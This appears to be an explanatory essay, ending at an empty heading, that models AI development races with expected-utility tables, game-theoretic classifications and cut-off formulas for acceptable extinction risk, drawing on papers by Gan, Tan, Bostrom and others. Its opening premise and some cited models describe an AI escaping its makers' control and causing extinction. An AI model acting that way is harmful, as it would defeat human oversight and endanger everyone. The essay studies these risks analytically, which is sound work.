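# AI races as gambles the racers accept: ex ante Pareto agreement and ex post catastrophe

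## How can a gamble be good for everyone beforehand and a disaster afterwards?

An AI race is a competition to build the most advanced artificial intelligence first. The racers may be companies or states. Each hopes to gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Each also puts everyone at risk, because an AI more capable than its makers might pursue goals they didn't intend, escape their control and cause human extinction.

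Writers often describe an AI race as a trap in which every racer would prefer that all of them stop, but none dares to stop alone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), for example, compares AI governance with coordination failures in labour markets and argues that universal restraint would be better for all than universal acceleration. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models rivals who deploy an AI even though its risk-adjusted value is negative, because each fears that the other will deploy first.

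But racers can also prefer a race to a joint pause, in which both stop. Suppose that two equally matched racers both put the chance of extinction at 20%. If the world survives, one of them wins, so each has a 40% chance of decisive advantage. Each judges that chance worth the risk, and would turn down a joint pause even if it could count on the other to keep it. Neither is making a mistake, given its own values and its own estimate of the odds. At the start, then, racing improves both racers' prospects as they see them, even though it has a 20% chance of killing them and everyone else.

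A race is a mutually accepted gamble if every racer prefers it to a joint pause. An incentive to race is not enough. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that share a risk of disaster and find that when the risk is low, each firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. Each may still wish that both would stop, just as a country that arms whatever its neighbour does may still welcome a treaty.

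### The payoffs

Economists usually analyse risky choices by expected utility. Each possible outcome gets a number, its utility to the person choosing, and the expected utility of the choice is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace the idea to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms ranks them as if by this sum.

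The table below applies the method to the two racers, A and B. A final state is a way the race could end. The joint pause is worth 0 to both racers, however the race would have ended.

| Final state | Probability | Race: A | Race: B | Joint pause: A | Joint pause: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | 40% | 100 | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| B wins | 40% | −20 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Extinction | 20% | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
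| Expected utility | | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A's expected utility from racing is 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−100) = 40 − 8 − 20 = 12. By symmetry, B's is also 12. Not racing would give each of them 0, so both prefer to race.

The utilities describe attitudes to gambles. A racer who puts the pause at 0, victory at 100 and extinction at −100 is indifferent between the pause and a coin toss between victory and extinction. If losing is at −20, the same racer would trade the pause for a one-in-six chance of winning and a five-in-six chance of losing. Many people would refuse the coin toss between victory and extinction, so their utility for extinction must be far below −100.

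The scale, on the other hand, is arbitrary. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a racer 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. With extinction at 0 and victory at 1, the loser in the table gets 0.4 (so W is 0.6), the pause is worth 0.5, and every choice stays the same. Because each racer's scale is arbitrary, A's 100 and B's 100 are not amounts of the same thing, and adding them would need further justification.

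Formal models produce the same pattern without hand-picked numbers. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms whose profits rise with their own capability and fall, by less, with their rival's. Safety research advances at its own steady speed. The firms can keep level with it and run no risk, or race ahead of it and risk a catastrophe that ends both firms' profits for good. The hazard is the rate at which catastrophe strikes. When both firms speed up, both earn more until then. So if the hazard is smaller than the extra profit growth from racing, perpetual racing is worth more to each firm than keeping pace with safety. For example, if profits grow by 4% a year when both race and by 2% when both hold back, each firm does better racing as long as the hazard is constant and below 2% a year. The firms count only lost profits as the cost of catastrophe, which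 makes the gamble easier to accept than it would be for owners who also care about their own survival.

### Improvement and efficiency

A Pareto improvement makes at least one member of a stated group better off and none worse off. Moving from the joint pause to the race takes both A and B from 0 to 12, so the race is a Pareto improvement for the group consisting of A and B. The choice of group matters because the race exposes everyone else to the same 20% risk with no chance at the prize.

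Pareto efficiency is a different property and is often easier to satisfy. An option is Pareto efficient for a group when no feasible alternative is a Pareto improvement on it. Such an option can be dreadful for some members, as long as every alternative that helps them would hurt someone else. In a textbook game from CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, two farmers, Anil and Bala, each choose between a chemical pesticide and a gentler method. Each gets 3 if both choose the gentler method and 2 if both spray. If only one sprays, the sprayer gets 4 and the other gets 1. The outcome where only Anil sprays is efficient, since every other outcome gives him less than 4. But it is not a Pareto improvement on both spraying, because Bala gets 1 instead of 2.

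An AI race can be efficient in this way. Suppose A is well ahead, with a 64% chance of winning against B's 16%, and the risk of extinction stays at 20%. A's expected utility from the race rises to 40.8 and B's falls to −16.8. If racing and pausing are the only options, both are efficient, because moving from the race to the pause would leave A 40.8 worse off, and moving from the pause to the race would leave B 16.8 worse off. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, and B has not accepted the gamble. A race may therefore be efficient only because one racer prefers it to every alternative. Conversely, an even race can be a Pareto improvement on the pause and still be inefficient, if both racers would prefer some third arrangement to the race.

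*The Tragedy of Productivity* acknowledges that a confident leader might rationally prefer the race to a cooperative outcome, but raises three objections: winners and losers both face extinction, no racer knows that it will win, and even a decisive lead may be temporary. The first two also apply to the evenly matched racers in the table, who accept the gamble anyway. The third is stronger, because a temporary lead is worth less. A and B would both prefer the pause if they valued victory at less than 70 instead of 100. Whether real racers should do so depends on how long leads last, and the paper does not estimate the payoffs.

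### Before, during and after

Whether a race counts as a Pareto improvement also depends on when one evaluates it. Ex ante, before the uncertainty resolves, one considers each person's expected utility. At the interim stage, some private or public information has arrived, but the outcome has not yet occurred. Ex post, one considers what each person actually got. *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information* (Holmstrom and Myerson, 1983) uses these stages to define six concepts of efficiency, which differ in the stage of evaluation and in whether they account for people's incentives.

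An even race can become the lopsided one partway through. Suppose that A and B start level and that after a year one of them pulls ahead, with each equally likely to do so. At the start, each has a 50% chance of becoming the leader, worth 40.8, and a 50% chance of becoming the laggard, worth −16.8. The average is 12, as in the table, so both accept the race. Once they learn who is ahead, the leader still wants to race but the laggard wants to stop. They disagree well before anyone has won or died, even though neither has changed its values or reasoned badly.

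Efficiency does not guarantee agreement either. Holmstrom and Myerson give an example in which the members of an economy may unanimously reject a decision rule that is efficient among the rules their incentives allow.

### When the outcome is in

The ex post view compares racing with the pause in each row of the table. In the extinction state, both racers get −100 instead of the 0 they would have got from the pause. If A wins, A gets 100 and is glad to have raced, while B gets −20 and would rather have paused. If B wins, the payoffs are reversed. At least one racer therefore does worse than under the pause in every final state, and each racer has a 60% chance of doing worse. But in two of the three states, the other racer does much better.

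Welfare economists apply unanimity to final outcomes through the ex post Pareto principle, which Mongin and Pivato (2016) define in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*. If everyone does at least as well under one option as under another in a given state, and someone does better, society should rank the first option higher in that state. Ranking the options overall takes a second principle, statewise dominance, by which society should prefer an option if it prefers that option's outcome in every state. Mongin and Pivato report that decision theorists find statewise dominance compelling. However, the two principles together don't rank the race against the pause. The pause is better in the extinction row, but in the other two rows one racer gains and the other loses, so the Pareto principle doesn't rank the options there. Dominance would require the same option to be preferred in all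 three rows.

The same gap arises in gambles that affect only one person. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, defend a principle close to dominance, that you should rank two options a certain way if you know you would rightly rank them that way in every possible state. They then describe a benefactor choosing a medicine for a child with failing sight. One medicine secures a utility of 0.8, and the other gives even odds of 1 and 0.65. The benefactor would choose the gamble if she knew the child would be lucky and the sure thing if she knew the child would be unlucky, so their principle "says nothing" about the case. Because the race involves two people, someone who minded B's loss more than A's gain could prefer the pause in every row, but that preference rests on a judgement about distribution that no Pareto principle supplies.

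The strict ex post Pareto principle can never rank a mutually accepted gamble below the pause. If the pause were at least as good for a racer in every final state, the racer's expected utility from racing could not exceed its expected utility from the pause, whatever odds it assigned. A racer who prefers the race must therefore gain from it in at least one state, and in that state the pause is not better for everyone. The principle cannot rank the gamble above the pause either if one of the possible outcomes kills all the racers. Economists who want to judge the race by its final outcomes need a further premise, such as extra weight for whoever ends up worst off, and the ex ante and ex post schools of welfare economics disagree about whether to add one.

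A looser complaint is that everyone would regret the race if it ended in extinction. This is true of the extinction row, but it ignores how likely extinction is. It would be just as true of a race with a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. Partners in most joint ventures would also regret them if they failed. Two partners whose restaurant goes bankrupt both wish they had never opened it, but few people would conclude that they were wrong to try.

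In the standard models of investment races that Tan reviews, a firm whose project fails loses at most the money it invested, and a rival can protect itself by waiting. But an AI that kills everyone also kills the rival that waited, and leaves nobody to pay compensation or try again.

The complaint may appeal to people partly because of those the table leaves out. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) considers the view that a whole population should never take a risk together, since bad luck would then mean catastrophe for all of them. He suspects that this view attracts people only because a catastrophe for one generation puts the existence of later generations at risk. Once the population includes everyone concerned, including future people, he finds it compelling to follow their expected utilities whenever they all share the same fate. A and B share the same fate only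 if they both die, and the table has no column for anyone else.

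## How much extinction risk would rational racers accept?

At a 20% chance of extinction, the race is worth 12 to each racer. At 40%, each has a 30% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing, so the race is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × (−20) + 0.4 × (−100) = 30 − 6 − 40 = −16, and both would refuse it. Racing and pausing are equally good at some risk between 20% and 40%.

To find it, let W be what a racer gains by winning, L what it loses by losing and D what it loses through extinction, all measured from the joint pause. Let p be the probability of extinction if anyone races. For A and B, W is 100, L is 20 and D is 100. If the world survives, each has an even chance of winning, so racing together is worth

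(1 − p)(W − L)/2 − pD

to each of them. The pause is worth 0, so both prefer the race when

p < (W − L)/(W − L + 2D).

For A and B the right-hand side is 80/280, which puts the cut-off at 28.6%.

Whether they would keep to a pause is a separate matter. If B stops and A carries on alone, A is sure to win unless its AI kills everyone. Racing alone is therefore worth (1 − p)W − pD, and A does better by breaking the pause when

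p < W/(W + D).

In the example, that means any risk below 50%.

If B is going to race anyway, A should race too, at any risk short of certain extinction. Stopping would let B win without making anyone safer, since B's AI could still kill them both. The term pD is the same whether A races or stops, so A's expected gain from racing is (1 − p)(W + L)/2, which is positive for any p below 1. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In Tan's model, a worse catastrophe raises the value an AI must have to justify deploying it, but not the value at which rivals start to deploy. It therefore widens the range of values in which they deploy at an expected loss, which Tan calls the suicide region.

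### Deadlock, Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt

The table gives A's expected utility from each combination of choices. B's is symmetrical.

| Risk of extinction | Both race | A races alone | A stops alone | Joint pause | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 60 | −36 | 0 | Deadlock |
| 40% | −16 | 20 | −52 | 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 60% | −44 | −20 | −68 | 0 | Stag Hunt |

At every level of risk, A would rather race alone than race against B, and would rather race against B than stop alone. Only the rank of the joint pause changes. At 20% risk, the pause ranks below racing together, so both racers prefer the race, and each would race whatever the other did. Game theorists call this Deadlock. At 40%, the pause ranks above racing together but below racing alone. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both would rather pause together than race together, yet each does better by racing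 whatever the other does. At 60%, the pause ranks first, which makes the game a Stag Hunt, in which each racer pauses if it expects the other to pause and races otherwise.

Only Deadlock is a gamble that both racers accept. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a treaty that punished cheating would leave both better off. In a Stag Hunt, both would hold back if they had good reason to trust each other. In Deadlock, they would turn down even a treaty that nobody could break. An outsider may struggle to tell which game the racers are in, because both sides race in Deadlock and the Prisoner's Dilemma, and also in a Stag Hunt if they distrust each other.

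Deadlock can also turn into a dilemma as risk builds up. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players choose safe or unsafe development in each round. Both get 2 if both choose unsafe and 1 if both choose safe, while a lone unsafe player gets 2.4 and a lone safe player 0.6. A single round is therefore a Deadlock. But unsafe play also builds up a risk of losing everything. Over the whole game, two players who always choose safe can expect 59 each, and two who always choose unsafe can expect 68 each times their chance of escaping disaster. The unsafe pair does better only if their risk of disaster is below 9/68, or about 13%.

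### Is the AI race a Prisoner's Dilemma?

Analysts often start from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) begins with one in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but sabotage each other instead. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find the same structure in the usual argument for racing. They dispute that argument, holding that racing isn't in a country's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

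*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, disputed the assumption. It argued mainly against Hunter Ash, who had claimed that countries can't deter one another from building AI the way they deter nuclear attack, because a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with once a rival's AI is running. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

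The essay's model has the same form as the one for A and B, except that the winner takes what it gains from the loser, so winning is exactly as good as losing is bad. Each side has an even chance of winning. The first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, can defeat or prevent all later ones, so only the winner's AI can cause extinction. If neither side builds one, nothing happens.

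Under these assumptions, the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma when p is below W/(W + D) and a Stag Hunt when p is above it. Ash's 50% is the right boundary only if extinction is no worse than winning is good. If extinction is 9 times as bad, the boundary falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. The essay treats a ratio of 9 as conservative. Fear of losing doesn't affect the boundary, because a racer who breaks a joint pause has no rival to lose to. Above the boundary, the United States and China could in principle keep a pause without enforcement, as long as each could check that the other was pausing too.

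The title overstates the argument, because the model's race is still a Prisoner's Dilemma at any risk below the boundary. Tan reports a similar boundary from Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in whose model mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Katja Grace argued less formally in *Time* in 2023 that the AI itself may win an AI race, whereas one side can always win a classic arms race. Grace (2026) argues more cautiously in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good, even for a selfish racer.

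The essay's main model leaves out Deadlock. If W equals L, a racer with even odds gains nothing on average from a perfectly safe race, so any risk of extinction makes the pause better and the first cut-off is zero. The author acknowledges in a footnote and in a reply to a comment that a Deadlock zone appears at low risks if losing is less bad than winning is good, but regards this as a side issue. Deadlock is a side issue for whether two countries could keep a pause, but it matters more than anything else in the model for whether they would want one.

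Comments under the essay give reasons to think the zone exists. One reader suggested that a victorious rival would be unlikely to wipe out the losers and might share most of their values, which would make L small. The reader also thought the gain from winning could be as large as the loss from extinction, or larger, because the winner might control the resources of a large part of the universe. But the reader doubted that real decision-makers reason this way, and added that for most people even a modest chance of killing everyone outweighs the prize.

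Another reader proposed a game in which everyone dies if anyone builds. Each side would then stop whatever the other did, which game theorists call Harmony. The author replied that the model yields Harmony only when extinction is certain, but that Harmony would cover a much wider range of risks if a loser's AI could also kill everyone. If A and B both finish their projects, and each project has an independent 20% chance of causing extinction, the chance that at least one does is 36%. That is above the 28.6% they would accept, so A and B would refuse a race that they would have accepted if only the winner's AI counted. If each project's risk were above 50%, each racer would rather stop even while the other raced. Tan's cancellation no longer holds, because A would now remove one of the two dangers by stopping.

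The risk may also depend on who wins. Grace compares the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than Bob. Tan calls this extra motive to race a saviour premium and sets it equal to D multiplied by the difference in safety. If A believes that its own AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and B's has a 30% chance, the difference is 20 percentage points, and with D at 900 the premium is 180. A worse catastrophe therefore gives A a stronger motive to race once B is racing, even though it also makes A favour a pause that binds both more strongly.

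### Changing the stakes

The next table varies one input at a time and keeps the others as they are for A and B.

| Change to the example | Both prefer the race below | Each would break a pause below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6% | 50% |
| Losing costs nothing (L = 0) | 33.3% | 50% |
| Losing is as bad as winning is good (L = 100) | Never | 50% |
| Extinction is 9 times as bad as winning is good (D = 900) | 4.3% | 10% |
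| Extinction is 99 times as bad (D = 9,900) | 0.4% | 1% |
| A has an 80% chance of winning if the world survives | 3.8% | 50% |

The risk that racers would accept depends mostly on D. A racer with D at 900 would stake its survival on victory only if it had at least a 90% chance of success, which is not a strange attitude, and two such racers would accept a shared risk of no more than 4.3%. A larger D shrinks the Deadlock zone but doesn't close it. When D is very large, the first cut-off is about two-fifths of the second, so there is always some level of risk that A and B would both accept. Only a larger L can close the zone, which happens once losing is as bad as winning is good.

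A racer may also care about winning only because it fears the alternative. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that states seek above all to survive. In their example, the United States believes that if it builds a superintelligence, it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it believes there is a 20% chance that China will build one, leading to either loss of control or Chinese dominance, which it considers equally bad. It therefore accepts the 10% risk and builds.

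But a country in that position gains nothing from winning except relief from a danger that a joint pause would also remove, so it has not accepted the gamble in preference to the pause. In the formulas, W is 0, both cut-offs fall to 0, and the race is a Stag Hunt at every level of risk. Katzke and Futerman reach the same conclusion, calling the race a trust dilemma, and illustrate it with payoffs of 10 to each state if both cooperate and 1 to each if both race. Their conclusion depends on the assumed motives, because a state that wanted dominance for its own sake, or a company that wanted the profits, would have a positive W and might prefer the race.

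### When one racer is ahead

If A's chance of winning is q when the world survives, the race is worth (1 − p)(qW − (1 − q)L) − pD to A. When q is 80%, as in the lopsided race described earlier, A prefers the race to the pause at any extinction risk p below 43.2%. B prefers it only below 3.8%, so both accept the race only below 3.8%. At a 20% risk of extinction, both accept as long as each has at least a 37.5% chance of winning if the world survives. A racer with less than a one-in-six chance of winning would refuse even a perfectly safe race.

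In this model, then, racers accept the most risk together when they are level.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* appears to find the opposite. It models two states that can each race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, and sorts the results into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both pause, in Preemption both race, and in Trust each pauses if the other does. In Subversion the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it.

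The leader can accept a pause in that model because it doesn't cancel the prize. If both states pause, one of them still wins in the end, safely, and with the same odds as in a race. A pause therefore protects the leader's position, whereas in the example of A and B it takes the leader's prize away. Because a joint pause removes the danger without changing either side's odds, both states always prefer it to a joint race, so Deadlock can't occur in that model. Such a pause is closer to a slow lottery, an agreement to develop the technology more slowly and safely while keeping each racer's chance of winning.

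The model also relaxes the assumption that a lone racer is sure to win. If the winner takes everything and the states are evenly matched and well informed about what superintelligence would require, a state that races against a paused rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. Each state then keeps to the pause if an uncontrolled AI would be more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. For A and B, by contrast, breaking the pause turns a payoff of 0 into near-certain victory, so at a 15% risk, extinction would have to be 5.7 times as bad as winning is good before either kept to the pause. Greater uncertainty about what superintelligence requires further weakens the temptation to race. Doubling the paper's measure of that uncertainty lowers the 1.6 threshold to about 0.8.

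### Aversion to risk

In the formulas, a cautious racer is simply one with a large D relative to its W. The difficulty is to know how large.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculates what one-off risk of extinction a planner should accept for an AI that would raise economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. With a coefficient close to 1, each doubling of consumption adds about the same amount to well-being, and the planner should accept a risk of up to 35%. The limit drops to 4.9% with a coefficient of 2 and to 1.9% with a coefficient of 3. At these higher values, no amount of consumption can raise well-being above a certain ceiling, so even an AI that delivered infinite consumption at once would raise the limit for a coefficient of 3 only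 to 2.6%.

Jones's planner has no rival and collects the benefits whenever the world survives, so the planner's limits correspond to W/(W + D), the cut-off for a lone racer. A limit of 4.9% implies that extinction is about 19 times as bad as the benefits are good. Two equal racers with those values would accept a shared risk of up to 2.0% if, like A and B, they would lose a fifth as much by losing the race as they would gain by winning it. With a coefficient of 3, their limit would be 0.8%. Even with a coefficient close to 1, it would be about 18%, so they would turn down the 20% gamble that A and B accept.

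These figures are for racers who want what money can buy. The ceiling on consumption has little bearing on people who want power, fame or the chance to shape the future, and a founder who has been rich for years may be racing for those things. Such a racer could have a much larger W than Jones's calculations allow. The acceptable risk is also much higher if AI prolongs life. In Jones's model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy to 200 years and raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29.0% with a coefficient of 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% with a coefficient of 3. Extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does, and they are in the same units as the years that extinction would take away.

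### Racers who expect to die of old age

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs the risk of extinction against the prospect of longer life. He likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He objects to the more common comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse superintelligence still die, whereas refusing to play Russian roulette keeps them safe. Suppose people have on average 40 years left without superintelligence, but would have 1,400 with it because they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching it then increases their life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where p is the probability of extinction. This is true for any p below 97.1%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit is 33.3%.

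For a racer, D is the 40 years it already expects to live and W is the 1,360 it hopes to add. The risk it would accept now depends on what the loser gets. If the medicine reaches everyone, the loser lives as long as the winner, so L is −1,360 and both racers prefer the race to a permanent pause at any extinction risk below 97.1%. If only the winner benefits and the loser keeps its 40 years, the limit is still 94.4%. With the smaller gain of 20 years, the limits are 33.3% if everyone benefits and 20% if only the winner does.

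Racers with less time left would accept more risk because they have less to lose. Someone who expects 10 more years and could gain 20 would accept a risk of up to 66.7% if the medicine reached everyone. Bostrom concludes that the old and the sick should, other things equal, want superintelligence sooner than the young and healthy. *a simple model of agi deployment risk* likewise finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggested the same might be true of the people in charge. The essay's author thought that the heads of AI companies might well take life extension into account, but that governments did not.

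The very high limits depend on treating every year of life as equally valuable, however distant. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, though it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Discounting future years matters even more. If people discount them at 3% a year and safety can't improve, in his model launching immediately is still best at a 20% risk, but never launching is best at 50%. The limit works out at about 44%.

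Life expectancy also leaves out much of what people care about. Bostrom acknowledges that an old person with a beloved grandchild may want to go more slowly, and he sets aside future generations altogether. Haggstrom, aged 58, writes in *full speed ahead* that he worries an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65, and he finds Bostrom's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. The limits of 97.1% and 33.3% come from comparing launching now with never launching. An ageing racer who could wait a few years for a safer AI might well refuse odds they would accept if the only alternative were never having AI.

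## Would a slower, agreed schedule suit every racer better?

So far A and B have had only two options, to race or to give up the technology. Suppose they could also agree on a slow lottery, in which both work more slowly and carefully. This cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 5%, and each keeps its even chance of winning if the world survives. Each then has a 47.5% chance of winning, a 47.5% chance of losing and a 5% chance of dying. The slow lottery is therefore worth 0.475 × 100 + 0.475 × (−20) + 0.05 × (−100) = 47.5 − 9.5 − 5 = 33 to each.

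The race is worth only 12 each to A and B. It is still a Pareto improvement on the pause, but it is inefficient for them even if they care about nobody else.

Racers with unequal chances would gain too. If A has an 80% chance of winning when the world survives, a slow lottery with the same odds raises A's expected utility from 40.8 to 67.2 and B's from −16.8 to −1.2. B would still prefer a pause, but it would much rather enter the slow lottery than race. If the odds of winning given survival stay the same, lowering the risk of extinction helps any racer that would rather lose than die, because it replaces some of the chance of extinction with a chance of winning or losing.

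The argument depends on four conditions. The racers must have the same odds of winning on the slow schedule as in the race, and agree on what those odds are. They must lose little by waiting. Slowing down must make the technology safer. And they must be able to hold each other to the deal.

### War as a costly lottery

Fearon (1995) made a similar argument about war in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He criticised the common view that war is rational when each side expects to gain more by fighting than by staying at peace, because war is a costly lottery and some settlement would be better for both sides. In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree how to divide it, or they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than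 $30.

Fearon therefore denied that rational states can ordinarily be in Deadlock, where there is no agreement that both prefer to war. A and B were in Deadlock only because no agreement other than the pause was on offer.

The racers can choose from a range of bargains, since a slow schedule need not give each exactly the odds it had in the race. Two level racers both prefer the slow lottery to the race as long as each has at least a 32% chance of winning if the world survives. If A is the 80% favourite, both prefer any slow schedule that gives A between a 57% and a 94% chance. B also prefers the slow schedule to the pause if A's chance is no higher than 79%. A leader could therefore give up a good part of its lead in return for safety and still prefer the slow schedule to the race. A slower race will often give the laggard time to catch up, so this leeway makes the condition about odds easier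 to meet.

A decisive advantage is harder to divide than $100. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that rivals can still gain from a bargain when the prize is indivisible. Two states that want the same indivisible territory would both do better to draw lots, with the same odds they would have in a war, because they would avoid the losses from fighting. Powell compares this to going to binding arbitration instead of court. In the slow lottery, the racers run a safer race instead of drawing lots.

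The waste in an AI race may be harder to notice than the waste in a war. A war harms both sides whoever wins, so they can see afterwards what they would have avoided by settling. If A and B race and the world survives, as it does four times out of five, the extra danger has done them no harm, so they can't tell from the outcome that the race was inefficient when they entered it.

### Three labs and a common rule

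*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much AI companies could gain from an agreed schedule. In the paper's model, three labs compete to get through a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets 5%, and the rest goes to serving customers. Computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs choose.

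A catastrophe caused by any lab's AI destroys what all three labs stand to gain. The hazard rises with the models' capability and rate of improvement, and falls as the labs learn about safety. A year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by almost two-thirds. A lab that slows down therefore reaches each level knowing more about safety, but it also spends longer at that level.

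If the world survives, the labs compete for a commercial prize. Gan uses a logit contest, in which a lab's odds against a rival depend only on how far apart they finish. Each month of head start multiplies the odds by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with one-third if all three finish together.

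Each lab tries to maximise its expected stake,

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πq + B).

Here e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe, where H is the total hazard over the takeoff period. T is the number of months the lab takes, and r is its discount rate, 0.25% a month. Π is the prize, q is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what the lab is worth without it. Gan sets the prize at three times B.

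An extra month of delay is easier to justify under a common rule, which sets the same pace for all three labs, than for a lab acting alone. Under the rule, each lab loses 0.25% of its stake to discounting and its chance of the prize doesn't change, so the labs as a group should accept the month if it lowers H by at least 0.25 percentage points. A lab that slows down alone also loses ground in the contest, so it loses another 2.5% of its stake, or 2.75% in all. Its delay makes only its own AI safer, and that AI accounts for a third of the total hazard. It will therefore accept the month only if the same delay by all three labs would lower H by at least three times 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points, which is 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

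The table gives the results. The last column applies the formula for a lab's expected stake and sets the race at 1.

| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe | Each lab's expected stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 1 |
| Race in which each lab counts all the hazard it creates | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% | 2.6 |
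| Race in which speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | 3.2 |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 3.3 |

Every lab's expected stake is about 3.3 times as large under the common rule as in the race. Each lab's chance of surviving rises from 25% to 94%, while discounting over the 51 extra months reduces the stake by only 12%. Even a rule that allowed no more than 12 months of delay would cut the risk of catastrophe to 47% and roughly double each lab's stake.

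Yet the labs would choose this race, with its 75% risk of catastrophe, over a permanent pause. A lab gets nothing from either a pause or a catastrophe, but the race offers a one-in-four chance of survival, and so some chance of the prize. Like the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, Gan's labs count only their own financial losses.

The inputs are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. Gan therefore assumes the racing speed and uses the model to calculate how much labs must care about finishing first to race that fast.

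The labs have much less to gain from an agreed schedule when racing is less dangerous. If racing carries a 25% risk, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the racing lab's hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percentage points. Gan's formulas then imply a schedule of about 48 months, which makes each lab's stake only about 1.2 times as large as in the race. The race is still inefficient, but a lab that doubts its rivals might not think the difference is worth a treaty.

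The middle rows of the table separate the two forces behind the race, the contest for the prize and each lab's neglect of the danger to others. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If each lab is first made to count all the hazard it creates, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39% of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. In the lower-risk case, it accounts for 69% if removed first, 20% if removed second and 44% on average. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard weighs every private gain from speed, including better odds of the prize, three times as heavily relative to that hazard.

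In the high-risk case, an agreement to share the prize equally could therefore achieve almost as much as a limit on speed. Publishing every advance immediately would also work in theory, since no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals would read what they published.

### What waiting costs and what it buys

For A and B, each percentage point cut from extinction risk is worth 1.4. Cutting the risk from 20% to 5% is worth 21, so they should accept any delay that loses them less than that.

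Gan's labs are patient, discounting the future by only 3% a year. They would still prefer the 69-month schedule to the race at any discount rate below about 31% a year. In the lower-risk case, they would prefer the race to the 48-month schedule once the rate exceeds about 10%, an ordinary return for investors to demand. Racers who expect to die before a slow schedule ends may also lose more from the delay than they gain from the lower risk.

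Delay helps only if the racers learn from it. If Gan's labs learned nothing from safety research, slowing down would just expose them to dangerous models for longer, and even a common rule would not slow them down. The labs would also need to use the time well. On the fast schedule, three-quarters of the hazard falls in roughly the last three months, so the risk depends mainly on how much they know about safety by then.

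It also matters who slows down. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), considers two countries, one six months ahead of the other. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%. If only the leader caps its monthly risk, the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe, considered by itself, falls from 75% to 65%, but the chance of a catastrophe from either country rises to 97%. The cap slows the leader near the end, when its models are most dangerous, so the follower catches up and has dangerous models too.

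If both countries pause for 24 months and keep working on safety, the risk falls to 7%. This assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other's AI. If the other country goes on to finish too, the same pause leaves a 79% risk, compared with 99% for a race. So a slower schedule is worth much more if it ends with one safe AI that can protect everyone than if each racer has to get through the danger separately.

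### Why racers might fail to keep a better bargain

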